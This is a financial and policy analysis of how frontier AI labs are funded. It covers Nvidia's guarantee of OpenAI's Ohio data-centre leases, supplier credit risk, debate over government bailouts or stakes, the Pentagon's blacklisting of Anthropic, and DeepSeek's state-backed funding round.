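OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia offers limited protection because, as State of AI pointed out, the debt arises only after OpenAI has failed to pay its rent. The promise would have some value if OpenAI ran short of cash for a few months and then recovered, but in a bankruptcy Nvidia would have to seek repayment alongside other creditors.

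Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI defaults in 2032, when all nine planned data centres are open and each lease has a guaranteed minimum value of $10 billion. SB Energy finds a new tenant for one data centre, on a lease worth $6 billion. Nvidia pays the $4 billion shortfall and claims it from OpenAI. If OpenAI's creditors get 25 cents on the dollar, Nvidia recovers $1 billion and loses $3 billion.

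But an insolvent OpenAI would probably default on all nine leases at once, and SB Energy would then have 4.25 gigawatts to fill in rural Ohio just after the best-known AI lab had failed. If the replacement leases were worth only $3 billion each, Nvidia would owe 9 × $7 billion = $63 billion. After the same 25% recovery from OpenAI, it would lose about $47 billion. Nvidia's loss per data centre rises from $3 billion to $5.25 billion because OpenAI's insolvency would both trigger the guarantee and make the sites harder to rent. Nobody has yet had to find a new tenant for an AI campus of this size, so estimates of what SB Energy would recover are guesses.

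The effect of Nvidia's backing on SB Energy's interest rate isn't public, but Nvidia's own credit is strong. In June 2026, Nvidia sold ten-year bonds at 4.95% and thirty-year bonds at 5.625%. SpaceX, which has an AI lab, paid about a percentage point more for the same maturities that month (5.875% and 6.65%), even though it is investment-grade. SB Energy's lenders will probably want a higher rate than Nvidia's bondholders get, because their claim on Nvidia is conditional and capped. Meta's Hyperion lenders, who also have a residual value guarantee, charged about 1.3 percentage points more than Meta's bondholders.

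### What Nvidia gets, and why it cut the offer

In exchange for the guarantee, the Ohio site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of chips installed there could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. In the quarter to July, Nvidia's computing and networking business made 71 cents of operating profit per dollar of revenue. At that margin, $150 billion of sales would produce about $107 billion of operating profit, slightly more than the most Nvidia could owe under the guarantee.

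That comparison makes the deal look better than it is. OpenAI already buys Nvidia chips, and without the guarantee it would have installed many of them elsewhere. Only the extra sales count as a return on the guarantee, and nobody outside the companies can tell how large they are. The guarantee also doesn't cover the chips themselves, so OpenAI still has to find the money for them.

In July, Nvidia was discussing a much larger commitment, with a $250 billion guarantee for the whole campus and $350 billion of financing for the chips, according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026). Nvidia cut the guarantee because its investors were worried about the risk, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Next Web in *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the guarantee fell from $250 billion to less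 than $120 billion and finally to $105 billion.

Nvidia may still provide much of the $145 billion cut from its guarantee. The campus is planned for about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, so the original $250 billion came to about $31 billion per gigawatt. The final guarantee comes to about $25 billion per gigawatt but covers only the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts, which at the same rate would add about $94 billion and bring the total to $199 billion. The reduction would then be $51 billion. The option is valuable to Nvidia's shareholders because Nvidia can see whether OpenAI is paying its bills before deciding whether to guarantee more.

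Nvidia explained that it had to get involved because the frontier labs are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit histories can support. The rating clause fits that explanation, since Nvidia is lending OpenAI its creditworthiness until OpenAI has enough of its own.

### How much OpenAI has promised to spend

Published totals for OpenAI's commitments range from $665 billion to $1.4 trillion. They measure different things:

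| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $665 billion | Purchase commitments at 31 March 2026 |
| $856 billion | Planned spending on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, as of July 2026 |
| About $1.2 trillion | PitchBook's total for infrastructure deals with seven groups of suppliers |
| About $1.4 trillion | Spending over eight years, as described in late 2025 |

The first figure is the best guide to what OpenAI owes if its business disappoints, because it comes from the company's financial statements. The larger totals can include deals that were announced but not final, such as Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The companies announced the plan in September 2025 but still had not signed it that December, according to Fortune's *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t* (2025).

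The $856 billion figure is newer, but it's a plan that OpenAI can change. It comes from a July presentation that the Financial Times obtained. In February OpenAI had given investors a target of about $600 billion, though Stan (2026) cautions in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that this earlier figure may have left out some infrastructure. Over the same five years OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion of cash, less than the $305 billion it had projected in May. Spending can rise while cash burn falls because partners pay for much of the construction.

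To meet the plan, OpenAI has to increase revenue from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or by about 77% a year. Its committed spending on computing starts comparatively low. PitchBook (2026) put it at $15 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028, when it would exceed projected revenue. If revenue grows more slowly than planned, the worst shortfall would therefore come after the data centres are built and the partners have borrowed the money.

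OpenAI can cover much of its projected cash burn by selling shares. OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of committed capital in March at a valuation of $852 billion. In November it raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). The November sale diluted existing shareholders by less than 1%. Together the two rounds equal about 48% of the projected burn, if all the money arrives.

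### Where the risk sits

By November 2025, OpenAI's data-centre and chip suppliers had about $96 billion of debt, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by Fortune (2025). SoftBank, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave had borrowed at least $30 billion of that. Lenders to these companies depend partly on OpenAI for repayment, even though OpenAI is not a party to the loans.

| Company | Role | What it has at stake |
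|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Shareholder, chip supplier, guarantor | Up to $105 billion under the guarantee, plus a $30 billion investment |
| Oracle | Builds and rents out data centres | About $320 billion of contracts |
| Microsoft | Cloud supplier with a stake of about 27% in late 2025 | Its shares and a $250 billion cloud contract |
| SoftBank | Shareholder, backer of SB Energy | $30 billion invested in early 2026, plus earlier investments |
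| CoreWeave | Rents out Nvidia chips | About $22.4 billion of contracts |

The contract figures overstate suppliers' possible losses, because a supplier that lost OpenAI as a customer would avoid some costs and could rent the capacity to others, though probably at a lower price.

The clearest market evidence is the price of insuring Oracle's debt. A credit default swap insures against a borrower's default, and its price is a yearly percentage of the amount insured. For Oracle, that price rose from about 40 basis points in early 2025 to about 198 in April 2026, so the cost of insuring $10 million of its debt rose from about $40,000 a year to about $198,000. If lenders expected to recover 40% after a default, those prices would imply that the annual chance of default rose from 0.7% to 3.3%. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance charge more than their expected losses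 to compensate for the risk.

OpenAI is one reason for the increase, as it was for S&P's downgrade of Oracle to BBB-. But Oracle also chose to borrow heavily and burn cash, and investors became more nervous about AI in general. Some of them also buy insurance on Oracle's debt as a bet against the whole sector. The 158-point rise therefore doesn't measure OpenAI's own spread, but it does show that lenders can charge even a highly profitable company more for the risk when it builds for OpenAI. Paying 1.58 percentage points more on $10 billion of new bonds would cost Oracle $158 million a year, which its shareholders would bear unless Oracle could pass it on in OpenAI's rent.

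Nvidia bears some of CoreWeave's risk. CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips and rents them to customers including OpenAI. Under a $6.3 billion deal that runs through April 2032, Nvidia has promised to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Deal Gives CoreWeave a $6.3 Billion Utilization Backstop Through 2032*. If OpenAI stopped paying CoreWeave, Nvidia could have to rent chips that it had sold.

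Nvidia could afford the Ohio guarantee today. The $105 billion cap equals about five months of its operating profit at the pace of the July quarter. But if OpenAI failed and SB Energy needed the guarantee, Nvidia would probably also be selling fewer chips and earning less. Nvidia has also promised its own suppliers $279 billion, up from $119 billion three months earlier.

### Is the money going in a circle?

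Critics worry that circular financing, in which a supplier's investment comes back to it as sales, makes demand look stronger than it is and leads investors to value both companies too highly. The purchases could also stop when the supplier stops funding them.

Under a September 2025 plan, Nvidia was to invest up to $100 billion in non-voting OpenAI shares while OpenAI bought at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, according to a summary by the investor Tunguz. Nvidia's rival AMD instead gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for a cent each, or $1.6 million in total. The shares work like a discount on AMD's chips, except that AMD's other shareholders pay for it and the discount grows if AMD's share price rises.

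Asked whether the Ohio deal is circular, Nvidia answered, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." It also argued that it could find another tenant if OpenAI left, because so many companies use its systems. The statement about the lease is accurate but incomplete. Nvidia gives OpenAI no cash under the guarantee, and pays SB Energy only after a default. But State of AI objected that the issue is whose credit persuades lenders to finance the building, not who pays the rent, and in Ohio that credit is largely Nvidia's. The ownership is also circular, because Nvidia (2026) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, whose shareholders already included OpenAI. The tenant and its guarantor will therefore both own part of the landlord.

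The charge is a weak explanation of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in early 2026, according to Yahoo Finance Canada's *OpenAI Finalizes $110 Billion Funding at $730 Billion Value*. If OpenAI spent all of that on Nvidia's chips, it would be less than a third of the $96.2 billion that Nvidia sold in the July quarter alone, so most of Nvidia's revenue must come from elsewhere.

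However, Nvidia appears to be giving its customers more credit. Its unpaid invoices grew by 64% in that quarter, to $63 billion, while revenue grew by 18%. Customers took about 60 days to pay instead of 45, according to Tunguz. At the old pace Nvidia would have been owed about $47 billion, so it was in effect lending customers an extra $16 billion. Some of that could be due to timing, since bills for goods shipped late in a quarter are often still unpaid when it ends. OpenAI's share of the extra credit is unknown.

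The charge is stronger when applied to OpenAI's ability to buy. Amazon, which sells OpenAI cloud computing, promised up to $50 billion in the same funding round. Together with Nvidia's $30 billion, that is about two-thirds of the round's $122 billion and more than twice what OpenAI expected to earn from customers in 2026. Microsoft's position is similar. According to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue in 2025 and paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development alone.

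OpenAI has outside customers, including about 50 million paying subscribers, and its revenue more than tripled in 2025. That makes the arrangement closer to a supplier lending to a fast-growing shop than to two companies trading the same money back and forth. Suppliers have long made such loans, and they work if the shop's sales catch up. But OpenAI's sales would have to catch up with commitments about 18 times its 2026 revenue.

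### Conditions on the money

Investors have also used their money to change OpenAI's legal structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a business that the nonprofit controlled and that limited investors' profits. Before October 2025, investors held convertible interests instead of ordinary shares. As OpenAI became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record the rising value of those interests as a cost, which added roughly $30 billion to its 2025 loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO*. This structure would have made the company hard for ordinary shareholders to value and awkward to list on the stock market.

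Investors in a $6.6 billion round in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit company within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but the total would drop to $20 billion if OpenAI had not converted by the end of that year.

OpenAI finished restructuring two months before the deadline. Its business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation keeps that right even if OpenAI sells new shares and reduces the Foundation's percentage.

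SoftBank's condition probably affected when OpenAI converted more than whether it did, because OpenAI already wanted to convert. Investors got the profit cap removed, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware helped preserve the nonprofit's formal authority. OpenAI had originally planned to end the nonprofit's control, and dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the two officials. It is unclear how independently the Foundation uses its authority, since most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

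Amazon also made part of its 2026 investment in OpenAI conditional. It agreed to pay $15 billion at first, and reportedly another $35 billion only if OpenAI listed its shares or reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. As much as 29% of the $122 billion round was therefore conditional. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but was still raising private money in November.

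A listing would bring in Amazon's remaining money and could help OpenAI earn the credit rating that ends Nvidia's guarantee. It would also make OpenAI answer to public shareholders and report quarterly results. The AGI condition gives OpenAI a financial reason to announce that it has reached AGI, so it matters a lot who decides whether it has. Under OpenAI's earlier contract with Microsoft, OpenAI's own board could decide. In October 2025, the two companies agreed to have an independent panel of experts check any such claim.

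## The US government as possible rescuer or shareholder

The US government has not signed a contract to protect a frontier lab's lenders or landlords, as Broadcom and Nvidia have, and in November 2025 it ruled out doing so. But it has since discussed owning part of OpenAI and has blacklisted Anthropic, so it can change what labs pay for capital without guaranteeing anything.

### The "backstop" remarks

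On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI wanted banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance its chips. She said the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee", which would make the financing cheaper and let OpenAI borrow more against each dollar of equity.

The second effect can be larger. A company with $15 billion of equity can buy $37.5 billion worth of chips if lenders will cover 60% of the price, and $100 billion worth if a guarantee persuades them to cover 85%.

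Friar wrote on LinkedIn that night that OpenAI was not seeking a federal backstop and that the word had muddied her point. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen released that week, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he expected the government to end up as the insurer of last resort for AI because AI would be so important to the economy. He clarified on 6 November that he had meant catastrophes, such as a huge cyberattack carried out with AI, not OpenAI's debts. He added that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

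David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, refused the same day. He wrote that the US had at least five major frontier model companies and that if one failed, others would replace it (Albergotti, 2025, *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*). A day later, unnamed officials said that a backstop was not under consideration (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*). Nine months later, Nvidia provided the guarantee that OpenAI's Ohio campus needed.

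Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was not satisfied, and in January 2026 she asked Altman when OpenAI would seek a taxpayer bailout. According to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), her letter cited two earlier requests. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House for tax credits, loans and "other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure. That October it had asked that a semiconductor tax credit be expanded to cover more of the AI supply chain.

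Not all of these requests are for bailouts. A loan or guarantee costs taxpayers money if the borrower fails, while a tax credit costs them money either way. The credit can also be worth more to the company. The semiconductor credit is 35% of eligible investment, or $3.5 billion on $10 billion of equipment. A guarantee that cut interest by two percentage points on $10 billion of debt over five years would save only about $1 billion. OpenAI's request for the tax credit may therefore have been more valuable than its more controversial request for a guarantee.

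### The government as a shareholder

The administration has been much more willing to buy shares. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 deals involving shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) by October 2026. The deals totalled about $30 billion, and many came with loans or supply agreements.

The US government's stake in Intel is the model for most discussion of government stakes in AI labs. The government paid for it with $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded, and took no board seat. The stake was worth about $41 billion in October 2026, down from a peak of $61 billion.

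In April 2026, OpenAI argued for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. In June, President Trump said he would discuss public stakes with AI executives. By July, OpenAI was in early talks to give the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). Altman wanted the other leading American AI companies to give 5% too. The shares would go into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money.

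Senator Bernie Sanders went further, with a bill for a 50% public stake. At the same valuation, half of OpenAI would have been worth $426 billion.

| Proposal | Terms | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9%, plus a right to buy 5% more if Intel loses majority control of its chip factories | Completed in August 2025 |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% from each leading US AI company | No deal; might need an act of Congress |
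| Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, on the Intel model | Not specified | Trump has said "I might" |
| Nvidia | Not specified | Reportedly under consideration |
| Sanders's bill | 50% public stake | Not law |

Trump said "I might" in a TIME interview, which CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* relayed around the start of October. A Reuters source said Anthropic had not discussed government ownership as of July. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported in December that Trump was weighing a stake in Nvidia, though he had said in November that he worried about legal problems such as insider trading. If he went ahead, the government would own part of the company that guarantees OpenAI's leases.

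A 5% stake would probably do little for OpenAI's credit rating, since it is well below the 20% that Moody's generally looks for. OpenAI also offered to give the shares away, so it would get no cash to pay lenders.

If OpenAI gave away a 5% stake, its other shareholders would break even only if the company's value rose by 5.3%, or $66 billion at its November valuation of $1.25 trillion. Cheaper debt could hardly add that much. OpenAI's suppliers had about $96 billion of debt in late 2025. Cutting the interest rate on all of it by a full percentage point would save about $960 million a year, and the suppliers would keep some of that.

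OpenAI more likely wanted the government's goodwill. Weeks before the talks became public, the White House had asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. Ziady suggested that sharing AI's profits could also soften public hostility to the technology. Government goodwill and a less hostile public would both be very valuable to a company that needs permits, electricity and permission to release its models.

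### How the Pentagon made Anthropic riskier to fund

Losing the government's goodwill can hurt a lab's business. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using its products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

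Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic was far more dangerous than losing that revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do defence work, supply Anthropic with computing and own shares in it. Hegseth's order, if read literally, would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

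Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, described the company's financing risk in a court declaration, which The Times of India reprinted in *Anthropic takes US government to court*. Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from investors but earned just over $5 billion of revenue in its history, so it could not pay for its own infrastructure. Rao feared a loop in which losing customers would drive away investors, and trouble raising money would drive away more customers. If the loss of confidence lasted long enough, he said, Anthropic's funding would cost more.

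The dispute disrupted about $180 million in negotiations with financial institutions, and one fintech firm halved a $10 million contract, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Rao had a reason to stress the harm, since Anthropic was asking the court to stop the government, but his statement is still unusually direct evidence of how a state can raise a lab's cost of capital.

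Investors did not leave, however. DIGITIMES Asia's *Inside the strategy of Anthropic's CFO as AI spending surges* put Anthropic's valuation at $380 billion in February, when it raised $30 billion. By May it was in talks to raise another $30 billion at a $900 billion valuation, according to Outlook Business' *From Airbnb to Anthropic*. Its annualised revenue had grown even faster, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $45 billion. At the May valuation, investors would be paying about $20 per dollar of annualised revenue, compared with about $42 in February based on the year-end figure. Fast-growing companies usually become cheaper relative to their sales, so the drop may not reflect political risk.

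The May price also doesn't show what a lasting ban would have done. The California court suspended the government's actions on 26 March, less than a month after they began, so investors in May were valuing a company that had mostly escaped the order.

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the cases have gone in opposite directions:

- **Section 3252 of the defence code** requires a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August the California court ruled that Anthropic didn't fit that definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its speech. It struck down the designation and the wider ban on contractors.
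- **The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act** covers manipulation of a product by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld this designation by 2–1. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Claude's built-in restrictions as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive.

The second designation remains in force. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). It also doesn't stop Amazon or Google from funding Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).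 The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought the court would probably grant it.

The Commerce Department may pose a greater risk to lenders. In June it imposed worldwide export restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. The department lifted the restrictions by the end of the month. Anthropic's commitments for the year to September 2027 average about $190 million a day, and suppliers would expect most of that money even if government restrictions forced the company to disable its best models.

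### The case that labs are too big to fail

Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, gives three reasons why the US government might feel it had to rescue OpenAI. OpenAI's failure could end the rally in AI shares, and presidents want to avoid market crashes. The company has also signed contracts with many businesses and foreign governments, which would lobby for its survival. Finally, the US wants to lead in a technology it considers strategically important.

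The rivalry with China strengthens the last reason. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued, according to Albergotti, that public bailouts follow naturally if politicians really believe the race with China is existential. The military also depends on frontier models to some extent. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and three days before he blacklisted Anthropic, Hegseth told the company that it had "exquisite capabilities".

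Leicht thinks the belief in a rescue helps OpenAI even if no rescue comes. An investor worried about an AI bubble would feel safer believing the government would rescue the company. Politicians would also hesitate to withdraw support for AI if they thought they would have to pay for a collapse. On this account, Friar's remark hurt OpenAI because it forced the White House to deny a belief that had been more useful when nobody discussed it.

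### The case that they are not

A bank failure can spread within hours, because depositors rush to withdraw their money and other banks stop receiving payments. OpenAI and Anthropic hold no deposits and run no payment system, so their customers would not lose savings if one of them closed. Moving to another model would be expensive and take those customers a few weeks.

Much of what a failed lab leaves behind would also remain useful. Leicht points out that other companies could take over its data centres and hire its staff, and that many of its commitments are for chips and buildings that don't exist yet. A court could also sell its models. The staff are a less dependable asset than the hardware. Albergotti gives the example of OpenAI's board firing Altman in 2023, when nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Such a move would have kept their skills in use but left OpenAI's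 creditors with very little.

A rescue would be unpopular, too. Leicht notes that OpenAI employs few people compared with the carmakers that Washington rescued. Some Republicans have already come out against AI, and he thinks left-wing populists could easily do the same. A crash would also weaken the strategic argument for a rescue, because voters would ask why such an important technology had missed its revenue forecasts.

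Sacks's argument is convincing if a single lab mismanages its money while its rivals prosper, but much weaker if demand for AI disappoints everywhere, because the companies that are supposed to replace the failed lab would also be short of money. The suppliers' guarantees make that worse, since one lab's default could leave Nvidia or Broadcom with a large bill just as their other customers were cutting orders.

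Even then, the government could protect the technology without protecting the investors who funded it. In 2009 it put tens of billions of dollars into General Motors and took the company through bankruptcy. The factories kept running, but bondholders owed about $27 billion got shares and warrants worth far less. The government could do the same for a lab, help its chip suppliers, or pay another company to keep the models running for the military.

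The Anthropic dispute suggests that Washington might not offer money. Before blacklisting the company, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The Pentagon wanted control over Claude because it needed the model, and that control does not help Anthropic's lenders.

A government rescue of some kind is therefore plausible if a crisis hits the whole industry, but unlikely if only one lab is failing. Lenders can't safely count on being repaid in either case.

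### Do lenders price in a rescue?

There is no good market evidence that lenders believe in a rescue. The obvious test would be to check whether, compared with spreads for similar borrowers, spreads on debt tied to OpenAI fell when Friar mentioned a backstop and rose when Sacks refused one.

But OpenAI had no traded bonds. Oracle and CoreWeave did, but the prices of those bonds depend on much more than OpenAI, and technology shares were already falling that week. Sacks refused only a day after Friar's remark. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose over a long period before and after the refusal, but Oracle's own borrowing explains that rise much better.

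The effect might also be too small to see. Suppose a lab has a 5% chance of default each year and its lenders would recover 40%, so they expect to lose 3% a year. A one-in-ten chance of a full rescue would reduce that to 2.7%. If Sacks's statement halved the odds of a rescue, the spread should have risen by about 0.15 percentage points. The average junk spread moved by much more than that, a full point, between late August and the end of November 2026.

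Lenders would not have asked for so much private protection if they had been confident of a federal rescue. They wanted Broadcom's guarantee on most of Anthropic's chip debt, and SB Energy needed Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus. Economists have estimated implicit guarantees for banks by comparing large banks' borrowing costs with those of small banks, but too few labs have traded debt for this method to work for them.

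### Terms for public support

If the government guaranteed a lab's debt, it would have to set a fee. In the earlier option-pricing example, a fair fee was 3.7 percentage points a year for a company whose asset volatility was 40%, and about 8.5 points at 60%. On $50 billion of debt, that is $1.85 billion and about $4.25 billion a year. A government that assumed 40% volatility when it was actually 60% would undercharge the lab by about $2.4 billion a year.

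Federal accounting makes the government likely to undercharge for guarantees. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, agencies estimate what a guarantee will cost and discount that cost at Treasury rates. They leave out the extra return that private investors demand for bearing risk, so a guarantee can look free in the budget even when no private company would offer it at that price.

Collateral would limit the losses, but chips lose value quickly. If the lab repays a fifth of the loan each year and the chips lose 40% of their value in the first, the chips will soon be worth less than the remaining debt. The government could require faster repayment or a claim on the lab's other assets. The models might be the most valuable of those, but the government would need people who knew how to run them if it seized them.

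Private lenders should also keep some of the risk, so that they have a reason to check the borrower. Suppose a $50 billion chip loan goes bad:

| Arrangement | If the loss is $5 billion | If the loss is $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Government pays 80% of any loss | Lenders lose $1 billion | Lenders lose $6 billion |
| Lenders bear the first $5 billion | Lenders lose $5 billion | Lenders lose $5 billion |

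The second arrangement makes lenders more careful about small losses. But they lose nothing more once losses pass $5 billion, so they have little reason to worry about a collapse in chip prices. The public would mainly be insuring against such a collapse, so the 80% rule looks better suited to labs, perhaps with lenders also taking a small first loss.

Warren complained that OpenAI would keep its profits but share its losses with the public. Shares or warrants would address this by giving the government part of the gains, as its Intel stake has so far. But they don't replace a fee for the guarantee, because their value depends on the lab doing well, and the guarantee costs the government money when the lab does badly.

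The government could also attach safety conditions, such as outside testing before a release, secure storage of models or prompt reporting of incidents. In September the leading companies signed a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, outside audits and security. A loan contract could make similar promises enforceable by letting the government withhold the next payment. That threat is credible while the lab can survive without the money. If the lab is close to failing, the government might ignore a breach to avoid causing a collapse whose costs it has promised to cover.

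Officials could use the same power to weaken safeguards. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the Pentagon demanded that the company remove restrictions on Claude. Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that the designation could discourage labs from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Officials would find it harder to sway independent evaluators or change a federal law than to rewrite one department's conditions.

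Owning shares would also give the government a conflict of interest. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a government with shares is a referee with a stake in the teams. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion at the November valuation. If delaying a dangerous model cut the company's value by 10%, the government would lose about $6 billion. It would also profit from restricting OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Altman's plan for the government to take 5% of every leading company would reduce the incentive to favour OpenAI, but it would give the government a larger financial interest in the whole industry's growth.

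An independent fund with non-voting shares would put some distance between the investment and the regulators, but the fund and the regulators would still answer to the same president. Another option is a golden share like the one in U.S. Steel, which SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* describes as a veto over decisions such as plant closures, without equity. A golden share in a lab could let the government block the release of a dangerous model without letting it profit from allowing the release. Lenders would probably charge the lab higher interest because the government could block sales the lab needs to repay them.

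## DeepSeek and Chinese state investors

The Chinese government already has a stake in a leading AI lab, which Washington has only discussed taking. The lab, DeepSeek, is based in Hangzhou and became famous in early 2025 for powerful models that it had trained cheaply. It sold shares to outsiders for the first time in June 2026 and again in October, raising about 156 billion yuan ($23 billion) in total. State-owned investors provided almost a fifth of that. No interest rate on any DeepSeek borrowing is public, so outsiders cannot observe its cost of capital and have to judge it from what shareholders paid and what they got in return.

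### Money from a hedge fund

DeepSeek began in 2023 as the AI unit of High-Flyer, a hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng that trades using mathematical models. High-Flyer paid for all of the lab's research, according to *DeepSeek，终于接下了这500亿* (慢放, 2026). The fund managed more than 70 billion yuan and returned 56.55% in 2025. Many hedge funds keep about a fifth of the gains they make for clients. If High-Flyer did the same, it earned very roughly 5 to 8 billion yuan that year.

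Such an owner could easily afford DeepSeek in 2025, when the company lost 935 million yuan and spent about 1.2 billion yuan on computing infrastructure. In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on renting servers and buying chips, according to 张, in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. Even a very good year at the hedge fund might not have covered that spending.

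Sources differ on why Liang ended his long refusal of outside money. Reuters, relayed in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, reported that he wanted to pay for computing and improve employee benefits. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* argues that the loss of staff, rather than a shortage of computing, forced him to accept it. Luo Fuli, a key researcher, had left for Xiaomi, and Guo Daya for ByteDance. A funding round puts a price on a company's shares, which makes them more useful for keeping employees.

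The round grew far beyond what DeepSeek needed to price its employees' shares, which suggests that its reasons for raising money changed. In early April it reportedly wanted $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion, which would have priced the shares but bought little computing power. About a month later the talks had reached $3 billion to $4 billion at a valuation of up to $50 billion, according to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026).

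### The June round

DeepSeek never announced the deal, and the best evidence of its price is a July stock exchange filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker. According to the filing, a fund Korrun had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies a value of about 351 billion yuan, or $52 billion. Jiuan Medical disclosed that it had paid 750 million yuan for about 0.21%, which implies roughly 357 billion yuan. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) put the total raised at about 50 billion yuan, based on Korrun's filing.

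An unnamed source told Jiang (2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*) that DeepSeek was worth about 400 billion yuan after the round. The filings are more reliable, but they don't show what kind of shares the funds bought.

Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself. The internet company Tencent invested 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. These outside investors hold their DeepSeek shares indirectly, through a limited partnership that Liang manages. They have no voting rights and can't sell for five years. They get financial information and priority to invest in later rounds, according to UDN's *傳DeepSeek完成逾2200億融資 特殊交易結構引熱議*. Liang's team also insisted on knowing who was behind each fund that invested.

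The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund got better terms. This $8.8 billion state vehicle, set up in early 2025, invested about $150 million directly in DeepSeek. It kept its vote and avoided the five-year lock-up, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Mint, carrying a Wall Street Journal report, added that the fund had at one point planned to lead the round. (慢放 names a different state investor, the semiconductor "Big Fund". That fund was in the talks in May, but the later reports on the deal's terms name the AI fund.)

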